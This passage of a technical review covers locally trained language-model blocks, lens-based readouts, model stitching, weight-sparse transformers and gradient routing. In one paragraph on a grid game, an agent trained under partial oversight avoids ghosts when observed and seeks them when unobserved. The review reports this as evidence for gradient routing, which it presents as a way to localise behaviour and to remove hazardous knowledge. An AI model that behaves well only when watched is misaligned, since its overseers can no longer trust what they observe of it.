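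The largest model in that earlier work was small by current standards, but Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SOLO*, have since trained models of up to 2 billion parameters locally. They changed the head's readout, the large table of weights that turns activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In most local training, each head learns its own readout, but in SOLO every head uses a read-only copy of the last block's readout, which is refreshed during training.

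Perplexity is $e$ raised to the loss, so a perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. With four blocks, SOLO's perplexity was 11.2% above that of end-to-end training at 340 million parameters and 6.1% above it at 2 billion. With two blocks, the gap fell from 3.6% to 3.1% between the same two sizes. All the models were trained on 15 billion tokens, so the largest got only about 7.5 tokens per parameter, and its gap might be different after full training. At the two smaller sizes, though, the relative gap stayed nearly constant after the first 2 billion tokens.

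SOLO makes it harder to explain how an early block got its weights, as does the gradient-matching penalty for image classifiers. No gradient passes between SOLO's blocks, but the early blocks learn through a table that the last block keeps changing.

### Representation myopia

Moon and colleagues plotted each block's own loss during training. In the 125M model with four blocks, the four curves were almost identical. The first block, with three of the model's twelve layers, predicted the next token nearly as well as the whole model, and the blocks above it barely improved the prediction. This pattern, the representation myopia mentioned earlier, also appeared in the 400M model.

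End-to-end training rewards a block for computing something that only a deeper layer can turn into a better prediction, but a local objective does not, because the block's own loss stays the same. The result resembles the flat probe curves of locally trained image classifiers. For those classifiers, there was also evidence that early blocks had lost information, but Moon and colleagues caution that their curves do not show such a loss of information.

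A stronger transformer head lowered all four curves but did not separate them, so the myopia remained. It also makes the first block's success harder to interpret, because the curve measures the block and its head together. In the four-block 125M model, one transformer head used more training computation than the three-layer block beneath it. Some of the first block's apparent skill may be in its head, which engineers discard after training.

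SOLO's results suggest a milder version of the same pattern. In the four-block model with 1.3 billion parameters, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 28.2 after the first block, 24.8 after the second, 24.2 after the third and 23.6 after the fourth. The second block clearly helped, but the last two, which make up half the network, lowered perplexity by only 5% between them. There was room to improve, since the end-to-end model reached 21.6.

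The heads make such a model easier to understand because they give a prediction in ordinary words at every boundary, showing which words change from one boundary to the next. Yin and colleagues did this for one passage. The first block already predicted most of it, and each later block changed a handful of words, most often ones that depended on an earlier mention. This suggests what the later blocks are for, though one passage is limited evidence. The objectives don't show what each block is for, since every block has the same one, as in the image classifiers.

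The later blocks could also be important despite nearly identical losses. Suppose a block raises the probability of the right token from 1% to 50% for one token in a hundred and doesn't change the others. The average loss falls by just 0.04 nats, which would be hard to see on a plot. If those rare tokens were the names in a legal document or the digits in a sum, the block would be essential. Finding such a role would require comparing predictions token by token. The heads make this comparison possible, but the published curves don't show it.

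### Asking a block to look ahead

One way to discourage myopia is to make a block predict further into the future. Moon and colleagues tried a head with two branches, one for the next token and one for the token after it. When they gave this task to every block but the last, block $k$ of $K$ minimised

$$\mathcal{L}_k=\frac{k}{K}\,\mathrm{CE}_{k,1}+\Big(1-\frac{k}{K}\Big)\mathrm{CE}_{k,2}$$

where $\mathrm{CE}_{k,1}$ is its loss on the next token and $\mathrm{CE}_{k,2}$ its loss on the one after. With four blocks, the more distant token gets a weight of 0.75 in the first block, 0.5 in the second and 0.25 in the third.

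This made the four-block models worse, raising the gap from 0.078 to 0.082 at 125M and from 0.075 to 0.086 at 400M. Giving the task to the first block alone, with equal weights on the two tokens, lowered the gap to 0.074 at 125M and 0.062 at 400M. The improvement at 400M is about five times the estimated noise, but the one at 125M could easily be chance.

Moon and colleagues suggest that predicting two tokens instead of one makes the first block keep broad information about the upcoming text, which the many layers above it can use. Near the output, they suggest, few layers are left to benefit, and the harder prediction of the second token competes with predicting the next one. They have not tested this explanation. If it is right, the best objective for a block depends on its position, and blocks would start to have different assigned roles, though "predict two tokens instead of one" still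 describes a role in little detail.

Their other attempt also failed. It used the contrastive objective from Greedy InfoMax, which had worked well on speech. In the first version for text, a block had to pick out its own later activations from candidates that all came from the same sequence of 4,096 tokens. The block's loss fell as low as 0.09 nats, against 8.3 for random guessing, so it was picking the right candidate almost every time. But the model's next-token loss stayed at about 7.25, compared with about 2.9 for blocks trained to predict tokens.

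The block had learned to use token position as a shortcut. Activations in a transformer carry the position of each token, so a block can identify the activations 5 places further on without representing anything about the content.

Moon and colleagues then drew the wrong candidates from the same position in other sequences, which should have made position useless by itself, and added the ordinary next-token loss. A block using position alone could not have reduced its contrastive loss below about 2.8 nats, but the actual loss fell to about 0.5. They attribute this to a second shortcut, in which the block combined position with a rough fingerprint of the document. The model did learn to predict text this time, but one boundary raised its loss by 0.154 nats, more than three boundaries had with the simple head.

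These blocks were tracking page numbers and letterheads, although they were trained to predict what comes later in a text and their low losses suggested that they did so very well. This is a serious problem for the idea that a block's objective tells an inspector what the block does. Blocks trained on speech could satisfy the objective in a similar way, because nearby snippets share a speaker, but there the researchers wanted the blocks to learn speaker identity and counted it as a success. A low local loss shows that a block has found some way to satisfy its objective, but an inspector still has to find out which way.

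### Reading predictions from end-to-end models

Built-in predictions would be a bigger advantage if nobody could read intermediate predictions from ordinary language models. Researchers have been doing so since 2020, with a method called the logit lens. Because a transformer has residual connections, its final activations are the activations at any earlier layer plus all the later updates. The logit lens leaves out those updates and applies the model's own readout early:

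$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\,W_U$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$, LayerNorm rescales it, and $W_U$ is the readout.

The logit lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2 and badly on several later models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that in BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens often returned the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo it systematically favoured some tokens over others, and the average prediction at most layers differed from the final one by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the average predictions of a small and a large model from another family differed by only 0.0068 bits. The lens fails because layers encode information in different formats, and its readout fits only the last layer's format.

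Belrose and colleagues therefore fitted a translator for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)=\mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ and offset $b_\ell$ are trained to make the result match the model's final prediction, while the model stays fixed. This tuned lens was much less biased and predicted text better at every depth. Causal tests also showed that directions in the activations that strongly affected the lens's output tended to strongly affect the model's output.

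*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes the plain logit lens's failure at middle layers as well documented. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, applied models' own readouts at intermediate layers and found that newer models generally matched their final output only near the end. They also calculated how many layers a model could skip while losing no more than about 5 points of accuracy, given perfect knowledge of when its early prediction was close enough. On a test of general knowledge, Llama 2 could skip 4.7% of its layers, Llama 3 0.2% and Qwen2 none. OpenAI's open-weight 20-billion-parameter model was an exception among the newer models, at 7.3%. Because these tests used no translator, the results may partly reflect differences in format between layers as well as how late the models reach an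 answer.

Yin and colleagues compared SOLO's heads with the logit lens, using models with 1.3 billion parameters. The table gives perplexity on 27 prompts. For the local model, the first three depths include the head's two layers.

| Depth in layers | 8 | 14 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLO, four blocks | 29.4 | 28.4 | 29.0 | 27.8 |
| End-to-end, logit lens | 1347 | 290 | 45.9 | 19.5 |

SOLO's early predictions also matched the end-to-end model's final choice of token 71 to 75% of the time, compared with 16 to 51% for the lens. The comparison favored SOLO because each of its heads had two layers trained for prediction, while the lens had no trained layers of its own. A tuned lens, or a two-layer head fitted to the frozen end-to-end model, would have made the comparison fairer.

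Isolating blocks doesn't by itself seem to make their outputs readable in a common format. On a model with 40 million parameters, Yin and colleagues bypassed the heads, applied the final readout to each block's output, and compared the top tokens with those from the logit lens on an end-to-end model at the same depth. With SOLO's shared readout, the top tokens agreed about 60 to 75% of the time. With private readouts, they agreed only about 10 to 25% of the time until the last block, even though the blocks were just as isolated. The logit lens is an unreliable standard, but the difference between the two local models is large and suggests that the shared readout causes the higher agreement.

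Engineers can also build readable predictions into an end-to-end model. In early-exit training, they attach prediction losses to intermediate layers without stopping any gradients, much like the auxiliary branch in Inception v3. A middle layer then has to support its own prediction and also help the layers above. The case for isolation needs a comparison with early-exit models, because if they gave equally readable predictions and were more accurate, isolation would offer little benefit here. Neither Moon and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues ran that comparison.

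A tuned lens shows a rough division of labour between layers in end-to-end models, which the flat curves of local training do not show. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied the lens to four models. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the first layer's top guesses were among the ten most common tokens, such as "the" or a comma, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers changed 60 to 80% of the early guesses. Words like "the" typically became the top guess around layer 5, and nouns and verbs closer to layer 20.

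The lens itself might favour common tokens when it has little information, so Gupta and colleagues trained a version that learned a thousand times less often from the most frequent token. The pattern remained. They also ran a test that doesn't depend on the lens. While a model answered a multiple-choice question, they replaced its activations at one layer with those from a question about whether a review was positive or negative. The model still answered with A, B, C or D after a swap in the early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a swap in the later ones. The change happened at about the depth where the tuned lens had shown the model settling on the set of valid options.

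That is better evidence about what depth is for than anything reported from a locally trained language model, though nobody has run the same tests on one. The comparison with Moon and colleagues' curves is also loose, because their first block contains several layers and a trained head, so some of the same guessing and revising could happen inside it.

Like linear probes, these readouts don't test whether the model uses the information they decode, which is why Barez and colleagues call the logit lens correlational. *PatchLens* (2026) explains that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and may depend on information that never appears as a top token. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examines vectors that steer a model's behaviour when added to its activations, although the logit lens can't decode them. Built-in heads have the same weakness, because the next block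 receives the activations, not the head's prediction, and might not use the information behind that prediction.

### Why lower layers may need correcting

If early blocks can nearly match the whole network, why does the whole network do better when its layers learn together? Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, offer a theory. They argue that a lower layer trained alone tries to explain too much, and that its features improve once higher layers take over the complicated part. Their example is a network that has to learn the function

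$$x_1^4+2x_2^4+0.1\,\big(x_1^4+2x_2^4+x_3^2\big)^2$$

The layers in this network square combinations of their inputs. The first layer to be trained can build polynomials only up to the fourth degree, so it should ideally learn $x_1^4+2x_2^4$ and leave the rest to the next layer. Trained by itself, however, it looks for the fourth-degree polynomial closest to the entire function, and that might be

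$$\big(x_1^2+\sqrt{0.1}\,x_3^2\big)^2+2x_2^4$$

A feature that should depend only on $x_1$ now also depends on $x_3$. If the layer is then frozen, the next one has to build on the faulty feature. If both layers train together, the upper one gradually learns the complicated term. This removes the term from the error that the lower layer is trained to reduce, so the lower layer can drop $x_3$.

The example also matters for interpretability. The layer trained in isolation learns a feature that mixes two inputs the target function keeps separate at that level, and joint training corrects this. This is contrary to the usual hope that a local objective gives a block a clearer role.

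Allen-Zhu and Li prove that joint training makes such corrections for a particular family of functions. Let $S_{\ell'}^{\star}$ be the ideal features of layer $\ell'$ and $S_{\ell'}$ the learned ones. Once the first $\ell$ layers fit the target with error $\varepsilon$, then up to constant factors

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert S_{\ell'}^{\star}-U S_{\ell'}\big\rVert^2\;\lesssim\;\frac{\alpha_{\ell+1}^2+\varepsilon^2}{\alpha_{\ell'}^2}$$

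where $\alpha_\ell$ is the size of layer $\ell$'s contribution to the target. These contributions shrink with depth, so training more layers tightens the bound on the features of the lower ones. The matrix $U$ is a rotation. The theorem therefore promises that a layer as a whole holds the right information, but not that any single neuron corresponds to an ideal feature.

The assumptions are strict. The activation function squares its input, the network has connections that skip layers, and the target comes from a network of the same kind. Each layer must contribute much less than the one before. The inputs follow a normal distribution or certain mixtures of normal distributions. The number of layers must grow more slowly than $\log\log d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, and $\log\log d$ is less than 3 for a million inputs.

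Allen-Zhu and Li prove that joint training succeeds on these functions and that several methods without a hierarchy fail. They say only that layerwise training seems unlikely to succeed, although Moon and colleagues summarise the result as a proof that it fails.

Their experiments on real images support the idea more directly. They trained the first nine layers of an image classifier on CIFAR-100, froze them and trained the rest, which gave 69.8% accuracy. Letting the top two of those nine layers keep learning raised it to 72.3%, the top four to 76.2%, the top six to 78.6% and the top eight to 79.9%, about the same as training everything together. The average correlation between a neuron's weights before and after this extra training was 0.96, so someone inspecting the filters might hardly notice a change that raised accuracy by ten points.

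It is unclear how far this applies to language models split into blocks. Each block in Moon and colleagues' models has at least three layers that learn together, so its upper layers can correct its lower ones. A deep head can also supply some correction, and Allen-Zhu and Li do not count training with deep auxiliary networks as layerwise training. Correction from the head could explain why replacing the simple head with a transformer head closed 22 to 41% of the gap, although a bigger head might help for other reasons.

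## Blocks that succeed separately and fail when joined

Moon and colleagues' language models lost some accuracy to gradient isolation but still worked, partly because each block learned from the actual output of the block beneath it. Blocks that never see one another's outputs during training may not work together. For example, one block might convert a sensor reading to Celsius, while another, trained separately on Fahrenheit data, turns on the heating whenever its input is below 60. Each does its own job perfectly, but together they will heat a room that is already at 25 degrees Celsius.

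*ZeroGraph* (Ramadan, Siavoshian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "blockwise trainability", which means that each block's own loss falls, from "compositional trainability", which also requires the blocks to do something useful when joined.

### Low denoising error and no usable language

Ramadan and colleagues took GPT-2 Large, a pretrained language model with 36 layers, and cut it into four blocks of nine layers. They trained each block separately to remove noise, an objective similar to that of DiffusionBlocks. For comparison, they also trained GPT-2 Large end to end, using about a million tokens of text for each version.

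The separate training went very well by the local objective. Every block's loss fell, and the assembled model's denoising error dropped by 99.44%, from 100.02 to 0.56. But the assembled model could barely predict text. Its cross-entropy loss on unseen text was 10.48 nats per token, close to the 10.82 that guessing evenly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give. The end-to-end version's loss was 3.63. Earlier text normally helps a language model a great deal, but it made this model's predictions 1.0 to 2.2% worse in all four tests at low noise levels.

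The researchers conclude that the blocks' representations did not fit together. That is plausible, but the individual blocks may also have learned the wrong thing. Toth and Oprisa found that blocks trained at low noise levels can read the answer off their input and ignore the preceding text. This shortcut would produce a model that gains nothing from context, and the GPT-2 experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

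Either way, someone who studied these blocks one at a time could have been right about each of them and still not have explained the network. "This block removes noise from its input with very little error" could have been true of all four, even though the network can't predict text. A description of a block holds for the inputs on which somebody tested it. To explain the network, an inspector also has to know what the block receives from its neighbours in actual use, and whether the next block can use its output. A related problem is leakage in concept bottleneck models, where one block passes the next useful information that the concept names don't describe.

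### Denoising blocks that do produce text

The GPT-2 result does not contradict that of Shing and colleagues, who got good text from DiffusionBlocks, because they trained their blocks from scratch and left the conversion of pretrained models to future work. The layers of GPT-2 Large had already learned to predict the next token as a single stack, and a conversion has to replace that arrangement. A million tokens is very little training for this. Shing and colleagues' models went through their training data ten times. One dataset contained about a billion words, so the model was trained on roughly ten thousand times as much text.

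The two groups also measured success differently. Shing and colleagues scored generated text by how closely it resembled human text and how well other language models predicted it, because ordinary perplexity is hard to compute for their method. Ramadan and colleagues measured how well the assembled model predicted real text. A model could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

Toth and Oprisa fill part of this gap by reporting cross-entropy for BlockTrain, their version of the method. They want many ordinary computers to train a model together over the internet, each holding only one block. Their best model had three blocks of four layers, trained from scratch to predict Wikipedia text byte by byte. The assembled model's loss was 1.359 nats per byte, against about 1.32 for an end-to-end transformer in the same setup. When six processors trained the blocks in parallel, regularly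 averaging two copies of each block, the loss was 1.385. So separately trained denoising blocks can predict text well when joined, at least in a small model with only 256 possible outputs.

These blocks may have fitted together partly because BlockTrain's workers all use the same table of byte embeddings and average their updates to it, so every block aims at targets in a common format. Yin and colleagues' shared readout seems to have had a similar effect. Ramadan and colleagues, by contrast, describe their denoising blocks as having private interfaces. Nobody has tested whether a shared table would have prevented the failure in GPT-2 Large.

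### Targets from a teacher

Ramadan and colleagues' own remedy was to specify what should cross every boundary. They ran a frozen, ordinarily trained language model, the teacher, over the training text and stored its activations at each boundary. Block $b$ then learned to turn the teacher's activations at one boundary into its activations at the next:

$$\mathcal{J}_b=\ell\big(F_b(h^T_{b-1}),\,h^T_b\big)+R_b$$

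Here $F_b$ is the block, $h^T_{b-1}$ and $h^T_b$ are the teacher's activations below and above it, $\ell$ measures the mismatch, and $R_b$ stands for any extra local terms. The blocks can still train on separate machines without passing gradients between them, since everything they need is in the stored data.

One study compared six ways of training TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters. In the "noisy" versions, a block also received a noisy copy of its target and had to remove the noise.

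| Training | Loss on unseen text | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end fine-tuning | 1.464 | 64.8% |
| Local, no teacher targets | 1.555 | – |
| Local, stored clean targets | 1.306 | 67.6% |
| Local, stored noisy targets | 1.317 | 67.3% |
| Local, noisy targets computed during training | 1.317 | 67.3% |
| Local, noisy targets, two blocks | 1.337 | 66.6% |

The version with stored clean targets passed the researchers' checks, which included whether the model used context and whether four generated passages avoided excessive repetition. The four-block versions with noisy targets failed the repetition check despite nearly the same loss. The loss measures each prediction after correct preceding text, but during generation a model continues from its own output, so an assembled network can have a good loss and still fail when generating text. The blocks were bit-for-bit identical when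 the teacher computed the same noisy targets during training, so storing the targets did not cause the failure.

Local training without a teacher did much less damage here than on GPT-2 Large. The loss was 0.09 nats higher than with end-to-end fine-tuning, so separate training does not always lead to collapse.

The clean targets also worked on Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. Three runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model with different random seeds gave losses between 1.276 and 1.278. Splitting that model into two, four or eight blocks gave losses of 1.294, 1.278 and 1.274. Earlier local methods usually got worse with more blocks. In this method, each extra boundary adds another set of targets from the teacher, which may explain why the loss did not rise with more blocks.

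These losses are lower than the roughly 1.44 from ordinary fine-tuning, but Ramadan and colleagues warn that this doesn't make their method better, since the two methods optimise different things. Their one run with 3 billion parameters supports the warning. The pretrained model started with a loss of 1.231, and the teacher, a version tuned to follow instructions, had 1.360. The separately trained blocks ended at 1.300, about halfway between. They had started as pieces of one working network and moved towards another. The experiment therefore shows that blocks can change separately and still work together, but not that they can learn language separately.

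The match at the boundaries didn't have to be exact. In the assembled model, each block receives its predecessor's output instead of the teacher's activations, and small errors build up. As the researchers gradually replaced the teacher's activations with the predecessors' outputs, the error at the last boundary rose from 0.14 to 0.67, but the loss stayed between 1.218 and 1.229. Multiplying the predecessors' errors by up to four raised the boundary error to 3.02 but the loss to only 1.280. A large mismatch can therefore be nearly harmless, while in the GPT-2 experiment a tiny denoising error accompanied a useless model. An inspector can't judge from the boundary error or the denoising error alone whether blocks work together.

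### Where the coordination comes from

Ramadan and colleagues write that "the teacher remains a global source of coherence". The blocks fit together because the teacher was already trained end to end, and its activations specify the input each block will receive and the output the next block needs.

Each block is trained to reproduce what certain layers of the teacher do, so its objective helps explain the block only if someone understands those layers. An interpretation of the teacher might carry over to the blocks, but an inspector would have to check it at every boundary, particularly near the output, where the errors were largest.

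Earlier work on separately trained blocks found the same need for a common reference. In *Deep Incubation*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe a conflict between training blocks independently and making them compatible. They first trained a very small network end to end. To train each block of the large network, they put it in place of the matching part of the small one, froze everything else and trained the block on the final task. The block learned to work with a rough version of its future neighbours. On ImageNet, their largest vision transformer reached 84.3% accuracy, compared with 81.6% for their end-to-end version. However, they trained the assembled network end to end for another 100 passes through the data, so its final weights do not come only from separate training.

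*Mixture of Training* (Sabry, Augenstein and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to a 1.3-billion-parameter language model split into two blocks. When the blocks were joined without further training, perplexity was 38.9 if they had learned without the small frozen network, and 20.3 if they had learned with it and the same data. It fell to 19.3 when the two blocks learned from different text, and rose to 24.8 with four blocks instead of two. End-to-end training gave 15.0, which the joined model matched only after longer block training and 30,000 steps of end-to-end training.

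*Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues, 2024) applied block-level training at a much larger scale. It trained more efficient replacements for the layers of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with the original model's activations as inputs and targets. The paper notes that later replacements therefore can't adapt to the errors of earlier ones, and that errors may compound. The assembled 51-billion-parameter model scored 78.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 81.7% for the original. Training the whole model to imitate the original raised its score to 80.2%. *MOSAIC* (2026), which uses a similar method on models that handle both images and text, also ends by training the whole model to fix problems caused by joining the blocks.

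### Stitching as a test of fit

Researchers can test whether two pieces of network are compatible by joining them, a method called model stitching. Simply plugging one into the other is too strict, since it fails even when the only difference is the order of the neurons. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, therefore put a simple trainable layer between two frozen pieces. If $r$ is the lower part of one network and $A_{>\ell}$ is everything above layer $\ell$ in another network $A$, the stitching penalty is

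$$\min_{s}\;\mathcal{L}\big(A_{>\ell}\circ s\circ r\big)-\mathcal{L}(A)$$

where $s$ is the joining layer, $\circ$ means that one piece feeds into the next, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the error on the task. A penalty near zero means that $A$ works about as well with the borrowed layers as with its own. In the heating example, a stitch that multiplies by 1.8 and adds 32 would make the two blocks work together, which would show that they differed only in format.

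Bansal and colleagues stitched together two image classifiers with the same architecture, both trained on CIFAR-10. One had learned end to end from labels. The other had learned its features without labels and used labels only to train its final classifier. Stitching raised the error by at most 3 percentage points at every depth they tested, so the upper layers could use either network's features. Across the same layers, CKA, a standard similarity score that is 1 for activations that match apart from rotation and scale, ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. Judging by CKA alone, some layers would have seemed quite different. As a control, the researchers stitched in untrained lower layers. The error then rose a lot, especially at later layers, so the joining layer was not simply learning the task itself.

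A successful stitch still doesn't prove that the upper layers receive the kind of information they learned to use. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained one network to recognise plain patches of colour and another to recognise greyscale handwritten digits. They then trained a stitch that matched each colour with a digit, so that red might become "0". The stitched network classified the colours with 100% accuracy, compared with the digit network's 99.0% on digits. Even random numbers worked, provided they formed a separate cluster for each class. Smith and colleagues think that stitching requires little more than well-separated clusters. The digit network's upper layers help to recognise digits in their own network but sort colours in the stitched one, so a correct account of those layers in one network would be wrong in the other.

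A failed stitch is also ambiguous, because the pieces may be incompatible or training may not have found a good joining layer. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that judging a stitch by the final output can be too forgiving, while requiring it to reproduce the activations at the join can be too strict, since later layers may ignore some of the differences. The paper proposes training the stitched network to reproduce the receiving network's activity from the join through the layer before the output.

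Stitching could help explain the GPT-2 collapse. If a linear layer at each boundary restored the model's predictions, the blocks probably differed mainly in format. If it did not, the problem might be inside the blocks, for instance because they had learned to ignore context. Ramadan and colleagues don't report such a test. Sabry and colleagues say that explaining their own mismatch would require measuring the joins directly, for example how similar the activations are on either side and how each layer's predictions change once the blocks are connected.

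## End-to-end networks made readable by other means

Engineers who train blocks separately have to find a way to make them work together. End-to-end training avoids this problem because the layers learn to work together from the start. If researchers can make end-to-end networks just as readable by other means, engineers have much less reason to train blocks separately.

End-to-end networks may also be more readable than people have assumed. A circuit is the set of neurons and connections that carries out a particular task. Researchers have often traced circuits through the features of a sparse autoencoder because they expected single neurons to be too hard to interpret. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) found that neurons in language models' feedforward layers gave as sparse a description as those features, and traced circuits through the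 neurons directly. Any training method meant to make networks easier to interpret therefore has to beat a stronger baseline than people once thought.

### Removing most of the connections

In an ordinary transformer nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron takes input from everything the layer can read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers at OpenAI in which most weights are zero. After every training step, they keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they keep shrinks over the first half of training, to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. They also zero about three quarters of the activations at the points where neurons read and write. Training is still end-to-end, with one loss for predicting the next token of Python code.

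A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept across many other neurons, so the researchers expected each task to need a smaller circuit. To test this, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they gave every node (a neuron, or a single channel that a layer reads or writes) an on-off switch, and trained the switches to minimise

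$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+c\,k$$

where $k$ is the number of nodes left on and $c$ sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. A node that is off keeps its average activation. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. Its size is the number of nonzero weights between the remaining nodes.

When sparse and dense models predicted the training text about equally well, the sparse models' circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. When the researchers switched off only a circuit's nodes, performance on the task collapsed.

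The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One early neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. These components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so someone could plausibly find the circuit without already knowing the task.

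Another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. If this explanation is right, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list wrongly. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. A successful prediction like this is better evidence for the explanation than a diagram of the circuit. However, the circuit's six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components that the researchers left out of their explanation have another 1,217. The researchers spent about a day on each of the three circuits they explained, and had chosen tasks that looked simple.

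In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the comparison on ordinary English. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks, but on a third only some of them did. Drori then gave the pruning method a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. No circuit for this task should have existed, but pruning found one of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

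Some circuits also worked differently from the full model. In one task, the model had to complete sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". If the two people always differ in gender, a circuit can succeed by matching Leo's gender or by choosing the opposite of Mia's. When both people had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Yet many of the pruned circuits got nearly all of these cases wrong.

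Drori blames the pruning and says the results reveal little about whether sparse training itself is promising. Part of the problem may be that Drori set removed nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages, as Gao and colleagues did. Still, the 16-fold figure depends on a similar search, and nobody has checked whether it holds under a stricter one. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) offer a different kind of support in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They examined weights one at a time and could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones, far more than in dense models.

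Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply large, regular tables of numbers, and zeros scattered through a table save them little work. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones. In work they describe as preliminary, they have instead tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a "bridge" at each layer that translates between the two sets of activations, much like a stitching layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark.

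### Deciding which examples train which weights

Gradient routing keeps a dense network and a single loss at the output, but lets a designer choose which training examples can change which parts of the network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by replacing a layer's activations $a$ with

$$m\odot a+(1-m)\odot\operatorname{StopGrad}(a)$$

where the mask $m$ depends on the example. Suppose $a=(2,5)$ and $m=(1,0)$. The next layer receives $(2,5)$ as usual, but on the backward pass the gradient reaches only the weights that produced the 2.

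Gradient routing falls between end-to-end and local training because it blocks the gradient only for some examples and in some places. If every mask is 1, the formula gives ordinary backpropagation. If the mask at some boundary is 0 for every example, no gradient crosses that boundary, and the layers below it need a local objective to learn anything.

In their simplest experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the code and 5 to 9 to the other, with a penalty that discouraged unnecessary activity. They then trained a new decoder on the second half alone. It could reconstruct 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same blur every time. The two halves had separate functions. In Béna and Goodman's experiments, cutting connections between two halves of a network produced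 this separation only when very few connections remained.

Routing a small amount of data can also affect how a network handles related text. In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to a single channel. Afterwards that channel was also linked to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", and adding a single number to it made the model write about California. They call this absorption. Their explanation is that once a region has learned a useful feature, it helps to predict related text, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from.

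Absorption seems to depend on letting the parts work together. The researchers tried to remove a small model's knowledge of forest stories using gradient routing and using DEMix, which gives each kind of data its own feedforward layers and runs only one set at a time. When some of the forest stories had no label, deleting DEMix's forest layers did not remove the knowledge, because the unlabelled stories had trained the general layers. Gradient routing removed more of it than retraining without the labelled stories did, though it also made the model worse at other stories. The result suggests that keeping parts strictly apart can make it harder to collect related knowledge in one place, although DEMix is not local training, since gradients still pass between its layers.

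The same idea worked for behaviour in a small grid game. An agent was rewarded for reaching a diamond instead of a ghost, but the trainer could only sometimes see which one it had reached. Ordinary training produced an agent that avoided ghosts when observed and went to nearby ghosts when not. Cloud and colleagues routed the labelled games to separate "diamond" and "ghost" modules. Using the diamond module alone gave better behaviour than the other methods, even when only 1% of squares were observable.

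The results on a larger model, with 700 million parameters, were less clear than the summary figures suggest. The researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on texts relevant to bioweapons, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the neurons had evidently become important for much more than virology. The expected difference appeared only after the researchers briefly trained the model on web text and then retrained it on two of the bioweapons texts. The loss was then 0.18 above its starting point on the bioweapons texts and 0.03 above it on web text.

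Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tried to prevent this in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). When they train on text known to be unrelated to the target topic, they switch off the designated weights so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feedforward neurons in each layer for biology. After they deleted these parts, the model needed 350 steps of further training to recover its knowledge of biology, as many as a model that had never seen articles on biology or related sciences. When they instead used a standard method for removing knowledge after training, recovery took only 50 steps. Reserving the weights slowed the learning of everything else by about 5 or 6%.

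They also measured how much knowledge ends up outside the designated region. They trained a smaller model on English and Spanish stories, leaving 144 million Spanish tokens unlabeled. After they deleted the Spanish region, the model did about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% had leaked into the rest of the network.

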